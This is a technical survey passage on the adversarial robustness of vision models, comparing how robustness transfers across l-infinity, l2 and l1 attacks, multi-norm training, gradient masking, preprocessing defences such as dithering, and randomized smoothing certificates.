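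Few augmentation studies measure worst-case robustness. Gao and colleagues and Alexis and colleagues ran no PGD or AutoAttack tests, and Siedel and colleagues included none in their main experiments. Augmentation probably offers little protection against such attacks, since training on random noise barely helped in Goodfellow and colleagues' test on handwritten digits.

*Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (2021) reports robustness to both corruptions and adversarial attacks for the same ImageNet classifiers. Its method passes training images through an image-to-image network and adjusts that network to make its output hard to classify. The table shows ordinary training and two of the method's four versions, each named after the image-to-image network it uses. The last three columns give accuracy under attack.

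| Training | Clean (%) | Mean corruption error | l2, 0.5 (%) | l-infinity, 1/255 (%) | l-infinity, 2/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.88 | 82.40 | 15.40 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| EDSR | 73.05 | 79.59 | 32.93 | 6.15 | 0.41 |
| VQ-VAE | 60.33 | 78.26 | 24.04 | 5.24 | 0.41 |

Both versions improved corruption robustness slightly, although the VQ-VAE version lost over 14 points of clean accuracy. The other two made the mean corruption error worse. EDSR roughly doubled accuracy under l2 attacks with a budget of 0.5, which suggests that adversarially chosen augmentations can build some resistance. But accuracy fell to 10% at a budget of 1.0, which is half the usual size. Under l-infinity attacks at 2/255, all four versions had accuracy below 0.5%.

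## Does robustness to one attack carry over to others?

Adversarial training usually uses one kind of attack, most often l-infinity changes of up to 4/255. Some of the robustness carries over to other norms and to somewhat larger changes, but how much varies widely. Two ImageNet models with about the same accuracy under the l-infinity attack can differ more than fivefold in accuracy under an l1 attack.

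### Why it need not carry over

The table describes four changes to a 224-by-224 colour image. The last column lists the standard budgets each change stays within (4/255 for l-infinity, 2.0 for l2 and 75 for l1).

| Change | Largest single change | l2 length | l1 length | Within the budget for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 150,528 values by 4 steps | 4/255 | 6.1 | 2,361 | l-infinity |
| All values by 1.3 steps | 1.3/255 | 2.0 | 767 | l-infinity and l2 |
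| 4 values from black to full intensity | 1 | 2.0 | 4 | l2 and l1 |
| 75 values from black to full intensity | 1 | 8.7 | 75 | l1 |

A model that resists every permitted l-infinity change may not have been trained on anything like the last two rows. But the permitted sets overlap. An attacker with the l2 budget can change about 16,000 values (11% of the image) by 4 steps each, and one with the l1 budget can change about 4,800 (3%). L-infinity training covers those changes, so some protection should carry over.

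How much robustness to one attack carries over to others depends on the network's sensitivity to individual pixels. For example, suppose two classifiers each compute a score as a weighted sum of an image's colour values. One gives all 150,528 values the same small weight, and the other gives 1,000 values a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0. In both, the sizes of the weights add up to 1,000. The table shows the largest change an attacker can make to each score.

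| Classifier | l-infinity, 4/255 | l2, 2.0 | l1, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights on all values | 15.7 | 5.2 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 weights of 1 | 15.7 | 63 | 75 |

Two weighted sums of the input are equally sensitive to an l-infinity attack if the absolute values of their weights add up to the same total. But if the largest weight in the second is 150 times the largest in the first, the second is 150 times as sensitive to an l1 attack. L-infinity training limits the total size of the weights but not how that total is distributed across the inputs. Deep networks aren't weighted sums, but their measured robustness varies between attacks in a similar way.

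### ImageNet models under unseen norms

Singh and colleagues measured this on ImageNet by running the full AutoAttack in all three norms on their own models and those of other groups. Every model in the table was adversarially trained in the l-infinity norm only, at 4/255. "Stem" again means a few convolutional layers in place of the patch embedding.

| Model | Trained by | Clean (%) | l-infinity, 4/255 (%) | l2, 2.0 (%) | l1, 75 (%) |
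|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Bai and colleagues | 67.4 | 35.5 | 18.2 | 3.9 |
| ViT-S | Bai and colleagues | 66.6 | 36.6 | 41.4 | 21.8 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Debenedetti and colleagues | 71.6 | 44.4 | 45.3 | 21.8 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Singh and colleagues | 72.4 | 48.6 | 38.0 | 14.9 |
| ConvNeXt-T with stem | Singh and colleagues | 72.7 | 49.5 | 48.4 | 24.5 |
| ViT-S | Singh and colleagues | 69.2 | 44.0 | 37.5 | 15.1 |
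| ViT-S with stem | Singh and colleagues | 72.6 | 48.1 | 50.4 | 26.7 |
| ViT-B | Singh and colleagues | 73.3 | 50.0 | 52.1 | 33.1 |
| ViT-B with stem | Singh and colleagues | 76.3 | 54.7 | 56.3 | 32.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B with stem | Singh and colleagues | 75.9 | 56.1 | 49.1 | 23.3 |

An l2 budget of 2.0 may be easier to withstand than an l-infinity budget of 4/255, so comparing the columns doesn't show what share of the robustness transferred, and it is safer to compare models within a column.

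The most striking comparison is between the transformer and the ResNet from Bai and colleagues, who had argued that transformers and convolutional networks are about equally robust once training is matched. Under the l-infinity attack, the two models differ by only 1 point. But the transformer's accuracy is more than twice the ResNet's under the l2 attack and more than five times under the l1 attack. Among the largest models, ConvNeXt-B beats ViT-B by 1.5 points in the training norm but trails it by 7 points in l2 and 9 in l1. Singh and colleagues conclude that neither architecture is the clear winner, which seems right, since the answer depends on whether the attacker will keep to the norm used in training.

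Higher accuracy in the training norm can also come with lower accuracy in other norms, which a developer who tests only the training norm would miss. Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-T beats Debenedetti and colleagues' by 4 points under the l-infinity attack but loses to it by 7 in each of the other norms. Augmentation seems to be part of the reason. When Singh and colleagues added heavy augmentation to a ConvNeXt-T, l-infinity accuracy rose from 41.6% to 46.5%, while l2 accuracy fell from 42.4% to 38.1% and l1 accuracy from 18.9% to 14.9%. With the convolutional stem, the same augmentation improved all three by about 5 points.

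The stem is a small change with a surprisingly large effect. In ViTs it consists of four convolutional layers, each of which halves the image's height and width and is followed by normalisation and GELU. In ViT-S it added 4 points under the l-infinity attack, 13 under l2 and nearly 12 under l1. The gain doesn't hold at every model size. After 50 epochs of adversarial training, a ViT-B with the stem was 2 points better than a plain one under l2 but 2 points worse under l1.

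Singh and colleagues also varied the width of the filters in the first layer of ConvNeXt-T's stem. Narrowing them from 7 pixels to 5 and then 3 raised l2 accuracy from 38.8% to 44.2% and 47.8%, and l1 accuracy from 18.7% to 21.2% and 27.7%. L-infinity accuracy fell from 47.6% to 46.2%. They leave open why the stem affects robustness to unseen norms.

The starting weights for fine-tuning also affect how well robustness carries over. Compared with random weights, ordinary pretraining improved ConvNeXt-T's accuracy by 4.5 points under l-infinity attacks, the type used in training, and by 13.5 under l2 and 10.1 under l1. A plain ViT-S gained 7.3 points under l-infinity but lost 1.0 under l2 and 2.5 under l1. So starting from a pretrained checkpoint can improve robustness to the type of attack used in training without improving robustness to other types.

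### Larger budgets

Robustness doesn't stop at the edge of the training budget. Singh and colleagues attacked the ConvNeXt-B with stem, trained at 4/255, with l-infinity budgets on both sides of that value:

| Budget | 0 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 75.9 | 66.9 | 56.1 | 43.8 | 30.4 |

When the perturbations are twice as large as those used in training, the model still classifies 30.4% of the images correctly, slightly better than the 28.7% for Debenedetti and colleagues' large XCiT, which was trained at 8/255 from the start.

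Singh and colleagues also fine-tuned a ConvNeXt-B with stem for 25 epochs at 8/255. This model had trained at 4/255 for only 50 epochs, compared with 250 for the one in the table. After fine-tuning, its robust accuracy at 8/255 was 33.2%, about 3 points higher than the longer-trained model's, and its clean accuracy was 71.7%, about 4 points lower. The fine-tuning itself may have gained more than 3 points, because the 50-epoch model probably started lower at 8/255 than the 250-epoch one. Even so, most of the robustness at 8/255 probably came from training at 4/255.

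Image size also matters, because an l-infinity budget applies to each value and a larger image gives the attacker more values to change. A 256-by-256 image has 31% more values than a 224-by-224 one, but testing the same ConvNeXt-B on the larger images, without retraining, raised its accuracy at 4/255 from 56.1% to 57.3%. At 8/255 and 320 pixels, accuracy fell to 27.9%, so at some point the extra pixels help the attacker more than the classifier.

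### Forty backbones on small datasets

Most developers have a few thousand images of their own and a choice of public checkpoints, and don't adversarially train on ImageNet. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* is the broadest comparison for that situation. It covers 40 pretrained models (backbones) of 5 to 90 million parameters, two losses (the standard adversarial loss and TRADES), and three training methods: full fine-tuning for 50 epochs, full fine-tuning for 5 epochs, and linear probing for 50 epochs.

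The researchers ran all 240 combinations on six datasets: Caltech-101, aircraft, flowers, pets, cars and satellite images of land use. The training sets range from 1,020 to 6,922 images. The researchers always trained with ten attack steps at l-infinity 4/255. They tested on clean images, AutoAttack in the three norms at the standard budgets, and common corruptions at severity 3 of 5, for a total of 7,200 measurements.

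The paper describes all five test conditions as unseen in training, but two of them, clean images and the l-infinity budget used in training, weren't really unseen. Only the other three (l2 attacks, l1 attacks and corruptions) measure whether robustness transfers.

On Caltech-101 and land use, the best configurations exceeded 80% accuracy in every condition, including the l1 attack. The published rankings add up each configuration's accuracies over the five conditions and six datasets, for a maximum of 30, so dividing by 30 gives its average accuracy. The rankings also include a Borda score, which gives a configuration points in each of the 30 tests according to how many others it beats. The table shows leading configurations after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, all with TRADES.

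| Backbone and pretraining | Type | Average accuracy (%) | Borda rank out of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B, labelled ImageNet-21k | convolutional | 66.0 | 1 |
| CoAtNet-2, labelled ImageNet images | hybrid | 62.5 | 2 |
| ConvNeXt-B, CLIP | convolutional | 64.7 | 4 |
| EVA-02-B, self-supervised | attention | 58.7 | 6 |
| Swin-B, labelled ImageNet images | attention | 60.2 | 8 |
| ConvNeXt-B, adversarial on ImageNet | convolutional | 55.4 | 9 |
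| ViT-B, CLIP, then labelled ImageNet | attention | 50.8 | 22 |

The winning ConvNeXt-B was consistently strong, ranking about fourth of 80 configurations on average across the 30 tests. With the standard adversarial loss instead of TRADES, it averaged 53.3%, nearly 13 points lower. TRADES also includes a loss on clean images, which probably helps in the two conditions without an attack. TRADES helped convolutional and hybrid models more than attention models, which did about equally well with either loss.

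Attention models are competitive with the top models, but the plain ViT is not. Its results also depend heavily on pretraining. The next table gives the same average for eight versions of ViT-B/16.

| Pretraining of ViT-B/16 | Standard adversarial loss (%) | TRADES (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, then labelled ImageNet | 19.4 | 50.8 |
| CLIP | 28.5 | 42.8 |
| Labelled ImageNet | 37.7 | 41.7 |
| Masked autoencoder | 35.5 | 36.4 |
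| Adversarial on ImageNet | 25.8 | 30.9 |
| Labelled ImageNet-21k | 29.1 | 30.7 |
| ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DINO | 22.1 | 17.8 |

This order has no obvious pattern. The CLIP model with further ImageNet training is the best of the eight with TRADES and the worst with the standard loss. Some of these runs probably trained badly. The researchers tuned each configuration separately for a fixed 140 minutes of computation, so large models got fewer attempts than small ones.

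These results also look worse for ViTs than those of Singh and colleagues, who found that ViT-B transferred to unseen norms better than ConvNeXt-B. The two can be reconciled, because Singh and colleagues trained on 1.3 million images, and ConvNeXt was still more robust in the norm used for training. The average in the *Guide* also includes clean and corrupted accuracy, so a model can rank high without transferring especially well between norms.

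### Does a robust checkpoint help?

With little training, yes. Robustly pretrained models took the top three Borda places both after 5 epochs of full fine-tuning and after linear probing. But the absolute results were poor. The highest average was 25.8% after 5 epochs and 30.4% with linear probing, less than half of what 50 epochs achieved. (The paper says that 50 epochs scored "61% higher" than 5, but the score was in fact about 2.6 times as high.)

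Five epochs is also very little training at these settings. Each weight update used 1,042 images, so the flowers dataset, which has 1,020, gives about one update per epoch. On the largest dataset, five epochs give about 35. An ordinary checkpoint can hardly become robust in so few updates, while one that is already robust only has to learn new classes.

After 50 epochs the advantage mostly disappeared, and the best robustly pretrained configuration ranked ninth. But the winning ConvNeXt-B was pretrained on the much larger ImageNet-21k, while all the robustly pretrained models used only ImageNet. Results are more mixed among models pretrained on the same images. The figures are again averages over all 30 tests, with TRADES.

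| Backbone, pretrained on ImageNet | Ordinary start (%) | Robust start (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 54.7 | 55.4 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 52.0 | 49.0 |
| ViT-B | 41.7 | 30.9 |
| DeiT-S | 22.9 | 44.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 29.6 | 32.8 |

With a robust start, DeiT-S's average nearly doubled, ViT-B's fell by a quarter, and the others changed little. Hua and colleagues found a large benefit from a robust start on Caltech-256, which has about as many images per class as these datasets. The results may differ because the *Guide* tuned separate learning rates for the encoder and the new classifier. That could limit the damage a random classifier does early on, which Hua and colleagues designed RoLI to prevent.

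The ViT-B results deserve some suspicion, though, and the paper's conclusion that robust pretraining helps larger models less may partly reflect how well those models were tuned. Linear probing on its robust ViT-B averaged about 5% with the standard loss, clean images included, so the classifier barely learned the tasks. Hua and colleagues got 48% on Caltech-256 under attack with linear probing on a robust ViT-B.

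It also recommends fine-tuning with a different loss from the one used in robust pretraining, because the best robustly pretrained configuration did so on five of the six datasets. But all the robust backbones were pretrained with the standard adversarial loss, so switching always meant fine-tuning with TRADES, which also did better on ordinary backbones.

### Agreement between rankings is not accuracy

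*A Guide to Robust Generalization* also reports correlation scores of 0.816 for attention models, 0.740 for convolutional models and 0.871 for hybrids. For each pair of test conditions on a dataset, the researchers ranked the configurations under both conditions and computed the rank correlation. They then averaged the absolute values over all pairs and datasets. The scores therefore don't measure the share of robustness that transfers.

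Suppose three models have 60%, 40% and 20% accuracy under the l-infinity attack, and 6%, 4% and 2% under the l1 attack. The rankings agree perfectly, so the correlation is 1, even though each model is only a tenth as accurate under the l1 attack. Because the score uses absolute values, it would also be 1 if the rankings were exactly reversed. Convolutional models have the lowest score of the three types but include the most accurate configuration.

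A wide spread in quality also raises the score. If some training runs fail altogether, they rank last in every condition, and that alone can make the rankings agree. A high score is still useful in practice, because it suggests that a developer who picks the best attention model under one attack will probably have picked a good one for the others.

Clean accuracy correlated most closely with accuracy on common corruptions and least closely with accuracy under the l1 attack. A developer who mainly worries about blur or noise can therefore learn a good deal from clean accuracy, but the only reliable way to check robustness to l1 attacks is to run them.

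The sum can be high even for a model with no adversarial robustness. With linear probing, an ordinary EVA-02-B averaged 27.0%, the second-highest figure for that method. In Hua and colleagues' tests, frozen ordinary encoders have almost no accuracy under attack, so nearly all of that 27% presumably comes from clean and corrupted images.

The appendix also seems to describe rotating through AutoAttack's four attacks, using a different one for each successive image. Normally, an image counts as correct only if the model withstands all four. If each image was tested against only one, the adversarial accuracies are too high, perhaps including the figures above 80%.

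### Patches and shifted edges

Some changes exceed all three norm budgets. An attacker who rewrites one 16-by-16 patch can change 768 values by the full range, producing an l2 norm of up to 28 (14 times the standard budget) and an l1 norm of up to 768 (10 times the standard budget). The patch covers only half a percent of the image.

Harmless changes can be just as large. If a photograph 224 pixels high shows a vertical boundary between a black wall and a white one, moving that boundary one pixel to the side leaves the picture looking the same but turns 224 pixels from black to white, a change with an l2 length of about 26. Small rotations and distortions shift every edge in this way. Resistance to small norm-limited changes therefore implies nothing about resistance to rotations and distortions, and a model needs separate tests for each.

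Singh and colleagues note that adversarially trained models are typically still vulnerable to attacks they were not trained on, citing Kang, Sun and colleagues' 2019 paper *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. Developers can train directly on a specific attack, as Xu and colleagues did with printed patches in a robot's view, but only if they anticipate that attack.

### Training on several norms

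Training against l-infinity, l2 and l1 attacks together may not make a model robust to all three, because in some cases robustness to one norm conflicts with robustness to another. Tramèr and Boneh proved this conflict in 2019 for data much like that in the toy model from Li and colleagues' work on ordinary fine-tuning.

As before, one strong feature equals the label (+1 or −1) 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise, and 10,000 weak features each have a mean of only $\eta=0.0233$ in the label's direction. The l-infinity attacker may shift every feature by up to $2\eta$, about 0.047. This setup adds an l1 attacker, whose changes may total at most 2 in absolute value across all features, enough to flip the strong feature.

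| Classifier | Clean (%) | l-infinity attack (%) | l1 attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the strong feature | 95 | 95 | 0 |
| Averages the weak features | 99 | 1 | 99 |

The l-infinity attacker can reverse the weak features but barely moves the strong one. The l1 attacker can flip the strong feature, but spreading the same budget over 10,000 weak features shifts their average by only 0.0002.

No clever combination of features escapes this. Take inputs with label +1 and let the l-infinity attacker lower every weak feature by $2\eta$. The strong feature still points to +1, and the weak ones now look exactly like those of the other class. Next take inputs with label −1 and let the l1 attacker reverse the strong feature. The result has exactly the same distribution: a strong feature that points to +1 and weak ones that point to −1. A classifier can't tell the two groups apart, so whatever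 it gets right in one group it gets wrong in the other. The same holds with the labels exchanged. For any classifier, then,

$$\text{accuracy under } \ell_\infty \;+\; \text{accuracy under } \ell_1 \;\le\; 100\%.$$

Photographs are less extreme than the toy model. Singh and colleagues' ViT-B has 50.0% and 33.1% accuracy under the two attacks after training on only one of them, though we can't infer from the toy model how close that is to the limit for real images. But they do report that, in practice, training on several norms gives worse results in each norm than training on that norm alone.

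The target is usually union accuracy, the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every attack. This can't exceed the model's lowest accuracy under any single attack. Singh and colleagues' ViT-B scores 33.1% in one norm and 50.0% and 52.1% in the other two, so its union accuracy is at most 33.1%.

The most direct method attacks every training image in each norm and trains on the most damaging result, which multiplies the computation needed for the attack. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021), Croce and Hein proposed an approach that needs less computation. They briefly fine-tune a model that is already robust in one norm, using what they call extreme norms adversarial training, where the extremes are l1 and l-infinity.

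A linear classifier shows why the l2 attack may be unnecessary. If neither of two perturbations changes its decision, no weighted average of the two does either. For budgets of 75 and 4/255, such averages include every perturbation with an l2 length of up to

$$\sqrt{75\times\tfrac{4}{255}}\approx 1.08.$$

That is a little over half the standard l2 budget. Resistance to the l-infinity attack alone would guarantee an l2 radius of only 0.016, and resistance to the l1 attack alone about 0.19. Deep networks are not linear, so this result motivates the method but does not prove that it works for them.

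In Croce and Hein's experiments, fine-tuning for three epochs on CIFAR-10 or one epoch on ImageNet was enough to make a model that was robust in any one of the norms robust in all three. Its robustness against the union of the three was similar to that of methods that need more compute. Their CIFAR-10 example was WideResNet-70-16, a large convolutional network. These models had already been through the compute-intensive first stage of adversarial training, so the result doesn't suggest that one epoch would do the same for an ordinary checkpoint.

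### When a gain comes from a weak attack

Robustness should hold against every attack that searches the same set of permitted changes. A defence that withstands PGD but fails against another attack with the same budget is not robust under that threat model.

When robustness to one attack doesn't carry over to others, the usual cause is gradient masking. Suppose a defence rounds each class score to the nearest tenth before reporting it. Nearly every prediction stays the same, but a tiny change to a pixel almost never changes the reported score, so the gradient is almost always zero and PGD has no direction to follow. An attacker can get round this with the straight-through estimator, which ignores the rounding when computing gradients. Using it is one example of an adaptive attack, meaning an attack designed with full knowledge of the defence.

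Several checks can reveal masked gradients:

- Attacks without gradients, such as Square Attack, should not beat gradient-based ones.
- Perturbations computed on another model should do less damage than direct ones.
- Accuracy should fall towards zero as the budget grows very large.
- More attack steps and random restarts should soon stop making a difference.

Passing every check is weaker evidence of robustness than withstanding an adaptive attack, because each check can miss a problem. SAFER passed some of the checks, but most of its gain for ViT-B disappeared under AutoAttack.

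Defences that process the image before classification are a clear example of robustness that shrinks when the attack changes. *Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) tested many of these defences with the small DINOv2 at a perturbation budget of 3/255. The attacks were PGD; MI-FGSM, which carries momentum from one step to the next; and SIA, which randomly resizes, flips, rotates and otherwise alters blocks of the image at every step and averages the gradients, so it tends to find perturbations that survive processing. The table shows classification accuracy.

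| Processing | Clean (%) | PGD (%) | MI-FGSM (%) | SIA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Mirroring the image | 94.8 | 31.5 | 6.3 | 1.2 |
| JPEG compression | 94.6 | 52.7 | 16.4 | 2.8 |
| Blur | 90.8 | 88.6 | 86.2 | 69.7 |
| Dithering, 3 levels | 91.7 | 87.8 | 85.2 | 75.2 |
| Dithering, 3 levels, then blur | 90.8 | 89.0 | 88.1 | 79.6 |

JPEG compression barely reduces clean accuracy and raises accuracy under PGD by 52.7 points, but under SIA at the same budget it adds only 2.4. The PGD results are misleading because even flipping the image left to right restores 31.5% accuracy, and an attacker who knew about the flip would compute the perturbation on the flipped image. These attacks have full access to the encoder and the classifier, but they were computed without the processing step, so they don't test the complete system.

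Belousov and colleagues propose dithering, which reduces each colour channel to a few levels and passes the rounding error on to neighbouring pixels. With three levels (0, 127.5 and 255), a value of 100 becomes 127.5. The error is −27.5, and 7/16 of it is added to the next pixel to the right, which lowers that pixel's value by about 12 before rounding. The errors spread through the picture and break up the perturbation's fine pattern. Using too many levels leaves the perturbation intact. With ten levels and no blur, accuracy under SIA was 2.1%.

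They also report that the defence remained robust to an adaptive attack that includes dithering in its steps and uses the straight-through estimator. Their description of that attack mentions dithering but not the blur that follows it. Blur is an ordinary weighted average with exact gradients, so an attacker could easily include it. Blur also provides much of the robustness, since it reaches 88.6% under PGD on its own, compared with 89.0% for the combination. A test that attacked both steps together would be more convincing.

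Adversarial fine-tuning has an advantage over such defences because it changes only the weights, leaving no separate processing step that an attack could fail to account for. It can still mask gradients, as the collapse of TGA-ZSR's robustness under AutoAttack suggests.

### A guarantee within a radius

Every attack leaves open the possibility that a better one exists. Randomised smoothing, the voting method from Shao and colleagues' comparison, avoids this by proving that no change within a certain l2 distance can alter the decision. If $f$ is the original classifier, the smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ chooses most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to the image:

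$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\,P\big(f(x+\nu)=c\big),\qquad \nu\sim N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the top class has probability $p>0.5$, then $g$ gives the same answer for every image within an l2 distance of

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

$\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $p$. For $p=0.9$ it is 1.28, so noise with $\sigma=0.5$ gives a radius of 0.64.

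The formula follows from the worst case, in which a flat boundary separates the noisy images that $f$ assigns to the top class from all the others. If 90% of the noisy images fall on the top-class side, the original image is 1.28 standard deviations from the boundary, a distance of 0.64. An attacker who moves the image 0.3 straight towards the boundary lowers the top class's vote to about 75%, and moving it 0.64 lowers the vote to 50%. The vote can't fall faster than this for a boundary of any other shape. The proof doesn't depend on the network's internals, so it applies to any classifier, including a vision transformer, and masked gradients can't affect it.

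Randomized smoothing also makes training on random noise useful against attackers. Noise with $\sigma=0.5$ has a standard deviation of half the colour range, and an ordinary classifier fails on such images. Fine-tuning on noisy images, or removing the noise before classification, raises $p$ and so enlarges the radius within which no perturbation can change the vote.

The guarantee is limited because the system can't compute $p$ exactly, so it classifies many noisy copies of the input and uses a cautious lower estimate. Even if 1,000 copies all get the same label, the estimate at 99.9% confidence is 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23 at $\sigma=0.5$. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, the radius is 1.91, still below the standard l2 budget of 2.0, and each decision takes 100,000 passes through the network.

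Raising $\sigma$ enlarges the certified radius only while the network can still classify the noisy images correctly. Covering an l-infinity budget of 4/255 requires an l2 radius of 6.1. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies of an image received the same label, reaching that radius would take noise with a standard deviation of about 1.6 times the full colour range, which would leave almost nothing of the image. A radius of 0.64 guarantees robustness to l-infinity changes of only about 0.4/255.

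The vote can also be stable but wrong, because the theorem doesn't guarantee that the top class is correct. The guarantee covers only perturbations within its radius, and rewriting a 16-by-16 patch can change the image by an l2 distance of up to 28, which is far outside that radius.
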